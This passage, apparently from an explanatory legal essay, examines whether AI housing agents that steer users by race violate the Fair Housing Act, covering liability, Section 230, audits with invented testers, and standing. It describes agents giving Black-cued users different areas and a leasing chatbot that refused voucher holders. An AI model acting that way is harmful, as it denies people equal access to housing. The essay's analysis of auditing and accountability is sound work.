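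Telling the company about the audit could strengthen the legal claims of users steered afterward. Suppose an auditor reports a 25-point gap in March. Engineers find that keeping profiles out of the search would remove most of it, but managers reject the change because users like personalized results. A user the agent steers in September has a stronger claim than one it steered in February, because by September people at the company knew that race was affecting the results and chose to continue.

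The company would cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will harm a group is not enough to show intent to discriminate. But *Feeney* was a constitutional case about a job preference for veterans that applied regardless of sex, whereas the housing agent's answers depend on the racial cue itself.

A company that started fixing the problem in March would be in a better position. The California Department of Real Estate's *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate* (2026) advises brokers that records of how they reviewed AI output may help show good faith. But companies also have an incentive not to test their agents, because knowing about a problem could count against them. Disparate impact claims weaken that incentive because they don't depend on what anyone knew.

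### When only race changes the result

This finding best supports a claim of disparate treatment, and the company's main defense would be that it did not intend to discriminate. The company might also object that a test user who writes "I am Black" is asking the agent to take her race into account. An auditor can answer that objection by placing the cue in an earlier conversation unrelated to housing.

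A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, but it fits awkwardly because it concerns neutral practices, and an agent that responds to race isn't neutral. The plaintiff could instead challenge the general practice of letting the model use profiles to pick areas. She would have to show that this practice harms real members of a group, whereas a paired audit uses invented ones.

The audit would help a plaintiff most in proving causation. The Second Circuit noted in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), a tenant-screening case, that appeals courts disagree about how strictly to read the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on causation. The Fifth Circuit reads that decision as requiring more than HUD's regulation does.

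The Act sets no minimum difference, and statistical significance isn't a legal definition of steering. But the size of the difference matters when one user sues, because she must show that her claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier invented audit with a 3-point average difference, the agent favored the White-cued user in 50% of real pairs and 39% of sham pairs. By subtraction, the cue accounts for only 11 of every 50 such cases, or 22%, though the true share could be higher. The audit could therefore prove that the agent favors white users on average even though no single Black user could prove that it had steered her. The need to prove individual steering would be less of an obstacle for the Justice Department, which can sue over a pattern or practice of discrimination.

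### When race changes how a wish is read

Suppose the nurses get similar homes until both ask for "a strong sense of community". Then the AME nurse gets Eastfield and the Lutheran nurse gets Northgate. Michael Akinwumi, chief AI officer of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), offers a good argument for calling this disparate treatment. He told real estate agents that "discretion in translating a preference into a place" is exactly what the Act regulates in human agents (Larsen, 2026, *The Fair Housing Question*). HUD's definition of intent would cover a well-meaning broker who made the same guess.

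The company would rely on the Supreme Court's definition of steering, which covers buyers interested in equivalent properties. If the two nurses mean different things by "community", it might be right to show them different homes. This defense would work if the AME nurse had said she wanted to live near friends from church, but it is weak if the agent's only evidence is the choir line. It is unsettled whether identical words make two requests equivalent when the speakers might mean different things.

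To prove disparate impact, the plaintiff would need evidence that real users often make such requests and that the answers disadvantage Black users. If the company claimed that it needs profiles to interpret vague requests, she could reply persuasively that the agent could ask users what they mean by "community".

### When groups want different things

In the earlier hospital example, group A's areas were less White on average only because more of its users had a stored wish to live near the hospital. A disparate treatment claim would probably fail, because the agent treats all users with that wish alike. The claim would be stronger if the company had chosen the wish as a cover for race, or if the agent had inferred the wish from a user's race.

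Disparate impact suits this case better, since a neutral practice produces an unequal result. But the company can argue that users' own requests caused the gap and that following those requests is what the product is for. If users stated the wish recently, the company should probably win, because the alternative is to show people homes they didn't ask for. Its case is weaker if the wish comes from a remark made two years ago, because confirming the wish before using it would serve the same purpose with less effect on group A. Courts have no settled rule for when an old remark still counts as the user's choice.

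### When the user asks about the neighbors' race

A user might write, "Find me a mostly white suburb." If the agent complies, it selects homes by the race of the people nearby, and HUD accepts that a broker may not do that. One could argue that this isn't steering, because steering restricts a person's choices and this user made the choice herself. An agent that gave the same list to every user who asked, Black or white, would pass a paired audit.

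Much depends on whether leaving out Eastfield "discourages" someone who had already ruled it out. The Act's wording also gives no obvious way to distinguish a white user who wants to avoid Black neighbors from a Black user who is afraid of being the only Black resident on her street.

A disparate impact claim would more naturally come from Eastfield's residents than from the user. They could argue that answering such requests for thousands of people deepens segregation. The company would reply that the users' preferences cause it. Refusing these requests, as Zillow instructs ChatGPT to do in its app, avoids the issue.

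### Broker, platform or developer?

A broker who uses a housing agent to prepare a client's list is the easiest defendant to identify. The California Department of Real Estate, which licenses about 434,000 people, warned in March 2026 that responsibility for a tool's improper communications rests with the licensee and the responsible broker, "not the technology provider". A broker's duty to supervise extends to AI software. Letting software do work that requires a license may be equivalent to giving that work to an unlicensed assistant, which is itself a violation. The North Carolina Real Estate Commission's *What to Avoid When Using AI Tools* also warns brokers that listing descriptions written by AI may break fair housing law.

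These warnings concern licensees' duties and don't exempt technology companies from the Fair Housing Act. Akinwumi told his audience that the Act holds professionals accountable, not the AI itself. That is true of the software, but the company that runs it may also be accountable.

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the Fair Housing Act, so a brokerage is liable for a salesperson's discrimination even if it did nothing wrong itself. Its owner isn't personally liable merely for owning it. The rule is harder to apply to software because it holds one party liable for another person's wrong, and a program isn't a person. A court would more likely treat the AI agent as the company's own tool, so a disparate-treatment claim would depend on whether the company itself intended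 to discriminate.

Many users will have no broker, and the CoreLogic case is the best guide to what happens then. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son, Mikhail, to move in with her, but her building's manager rejected him after CoreLogic's software reported a criminal record. The record was a pending shoplifting charge, which Pennsylvania later withdrew. Arroyo sued CoreLogic, arguing that such screening disproportionately excludes Hispanic applicants.

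The Second Circuit held that the Act can apply to any type of defendant, but only if the defendant directly caused the harm. CoreLogic had not, because the manager chose which offenses counted, how far back to look and who saw the full report, and made the final decision. The court also rejected the argument that CoreLogic should have prevented misuse by limiting what its software could report.

A platform whose agent picks suburbs and shows homes to the user is a much more direct cause than CoreLogic was, because no landlord or broker makes a decision in between. A developer that only supplies a model to a property site looks more like CoreLogic, especially if the site writes the instructions and supplies the profiles and listings. When ChatGPT chooses the suburb, OpenAI is both developer and platform.

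The court's examples of possible defendants include a real estate agent who steers, even though a human broker's clients are free to search elsewhere. That weakens the defense a platform could argue, that its users have the same freedom. The decision binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

### Would Section 230 protect the company?

A platform might also claim immunity under Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's content and which Facebook invoked over its ads. The leading housing case concerned Roommates.com, a site with about 150,000 listings that matched people with spare rooms to people looking for one. The site required users to choose from set answers about sex, sexual orientation and family status. In *Fair Housing Coun., San Fernando v. Roommates. Com* (Kozinski, 2008), the Ninth Circuit denied it immunity for this part of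 its service.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008) summarizes the test. A site may lose its immunity if it "materially contributes" to the illegal content, but not if it only provides "neutral" tools. By requiring the answers, Roommates.com had become something like a co-developer of them, as the digital rights group EFF puts it. (The site still won in the end. In 2012 the same court decided that the Act doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.)

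A housing agent writes its own descriptions, so the company would find it hard to attribute them to someone else. Responsibility for ranking is less clear, because the listings come from other people and sorting them can seem neutral. But if the order changes with the user's race, the company's software has added what makes the result unlawful. No court appears to have ruled on this for a housing agent.

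### Complaints so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have filed a steering complaint against an AI housing agent. The closest case involves a landlord's leasing chatbot, which told Elizabeth Richardson, a Black renter with a federal housing voucher, that an apartment complex in Wheeling, Illinois, wouldn't accept the voucher. The fair housing group Open Communities (2024) then investigated the chatbot's replies at more than 100 properties managed by the same company, Harbor Group. In September 2023, Open Communities and Richardson sued Harbor Group and PERQ, which supplied the software.

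The plaintiffs used both legal theories. The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023) reports that they accused the companies of having "intentionally employed" the system. It also cites the group's figure that 78% of voucher recipients in Illinois are Black.

The parties settled in January 2024. According to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*, Harbor agreed to report on voucher applications in eight states for two years, and PERQ agreed not to supply bots that automatically turn voucher holders away. Neither admitted wrongdoing. The settlement sets no precedent, but it shows that a software vendor can end up with obligations of its own. The case was also much easier to prove than steering would be, because the refusals were preprogrammed and Richardson could see hers on the screen, while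 neither nurse would see anything wrong with her own list.

The screening company SafeRent also settled, agreeing in 2024 to pay $2.275 million over its effect on Black and Hispanic applicants and voucher holders, according to Jinbo Chen, who founded a company that builds AI for landlords.

### Who can sue over a test?

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an actual injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester can have such an injury. Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, asked about apartments near Richmond, Virginia, on the same days in 1978. They alleged that Havens told Coleman it had no apartments available and told Willis it did.

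Section 804(d) of the Act makes it illegal to tell "any person", because of race, that an available home is unavailable. The lie therefore violated Coleman's legal right to truthful information, even though she expected it and didn't want an apartment. Willis had been told the truth, so he had no claim as a tester. Both could still try to prove that steering had deprived them of the benefits of an integrated neighborhood, but they would have to show that it had affected the area where they lived. Eastfield's residents would need to show the same.

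An automated tester is in a weaker position than Coleman, because a script isn't a person and an auditor who sends 14,400 prompts and reads few of the answers will struggle to say whom the agent misled. Someone who opens an account, asks for a home and reads the reply is in a position much closer to Coleman's. The law is unsettled on whether that person must belong to the group the profile suggests. The words "any person" favor a white tester with a Black-sounding profile, but an opponent would say that the agent never treated the tester differently because of his own race.

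Steering by omission is harder to bring a claim over. The company in *Havens* allegedly lied to Coleman, whereas an agent that lists five homes in Eastfield has said nothing false about Northgate. An auditor who wants a usable claim should therefore have both testers ask directly whether anything is available in Northgate for $350,000. If the agent falsely says no only to the tester playing the AME nurse, that tester has an injury very like Coleman's.

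Standing to sue has narrowed more for organizations. In *Havens*, HOME, which employed Coleman and Willis, could sue because the alleged steering had impaired its housing counseling and drained its resources. Many courts later accepted almost any diversion of resources as an injury, until the Supreme Court decided *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The case was about an abortion drug, but the Court ruled generally that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against a defendant. It called *Havens* "an unusual case" and stressed that the false information had interfered with HOME's counseling service.

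This soon affected fair housing groups. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit held in *Fair Housing Center of Metropolitan Detroit v. Singh Senior Living, LLC* that spending money on testing isn't enough by itself to give a group standing. It sent the case back so the group could try to show interference with its core work, and left open whether receiving false information could be enough. In the CoreLogic case, the Second Circuit ruled that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no standing, although the center had investigated the company and rewritten its own training.

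A group that only audits housing agents would probably lose on the same ground. A group would have a better argument if its counselors used an agent to find homes for clients and got worse lists for their Black clients. A group could also use its audit to support a real user's lawsuit, if it can find a user who suspects steering.

The federal standing rule doesn't bind state agencies, and testing groups can file complaints with them. *Greystar faces 114 housing voucher discrimination complaints* (Han, 2026) reports that the Housing Rights Initiative filed 114 administrative complaints in six states and Washington, D.C., after undercover calls to properties run by the landlord Greystar. The complaints concerned refusals of vouchers, not AI, but an audit could lead to similar complaints. State attorneys general can also open their own investigations.

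### Access and money for testers

Chen points out that a group could send a leasing chatbot dozens of inquiries in an afternoon. But housing agents often require an account, unlike a broker anyone could phone, and many companies' terms of service forbid false accounts and automated use. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge concluded that researchers who planned to test hiring websites with invented users would not commit a federal computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. A company could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. Volunteers who type requests into their own accounts avoid most of this risk.

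Private groups with grants from HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program handled about 75% of US housing discrimination complaints in 2024, according to Blackwell (2026) in *National Fair Housing Alliance Files Lawsuit to Preserve Fair Housing Funding*. Relman Colfax's *2425 FHIP III Temporary Restraining Order Brief* quotes the Act as saying that the program's purposes include developing responses to "new or sophisticated forms of discrimination". Auditing a housing agent seems to fit that purpose.

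HUD has repeatedly tried to cut this money. NFHA's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026) recounts the dispute from the perspective of the groups that sued. In March 2025 a court ordered HUD to restore grants it had terminated for more than 60 organizations, and another court later stopped it from withholding the 2024 funds. HUD then published a plan for the 2025 funds that gave nothing to the part of the program that pays for investigations and testing. On August 26, 2026, Judge Myong Joun threw out that plan and told HUD to distribute the money under the previous year's structure. The order doesn't cover HUD's notices for 2026, which the groups are also challenging.

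The cuts have already led some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services, according to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). Private groups and the Justice Department processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. The drop may reflect lost capacity as much as less discrimination.
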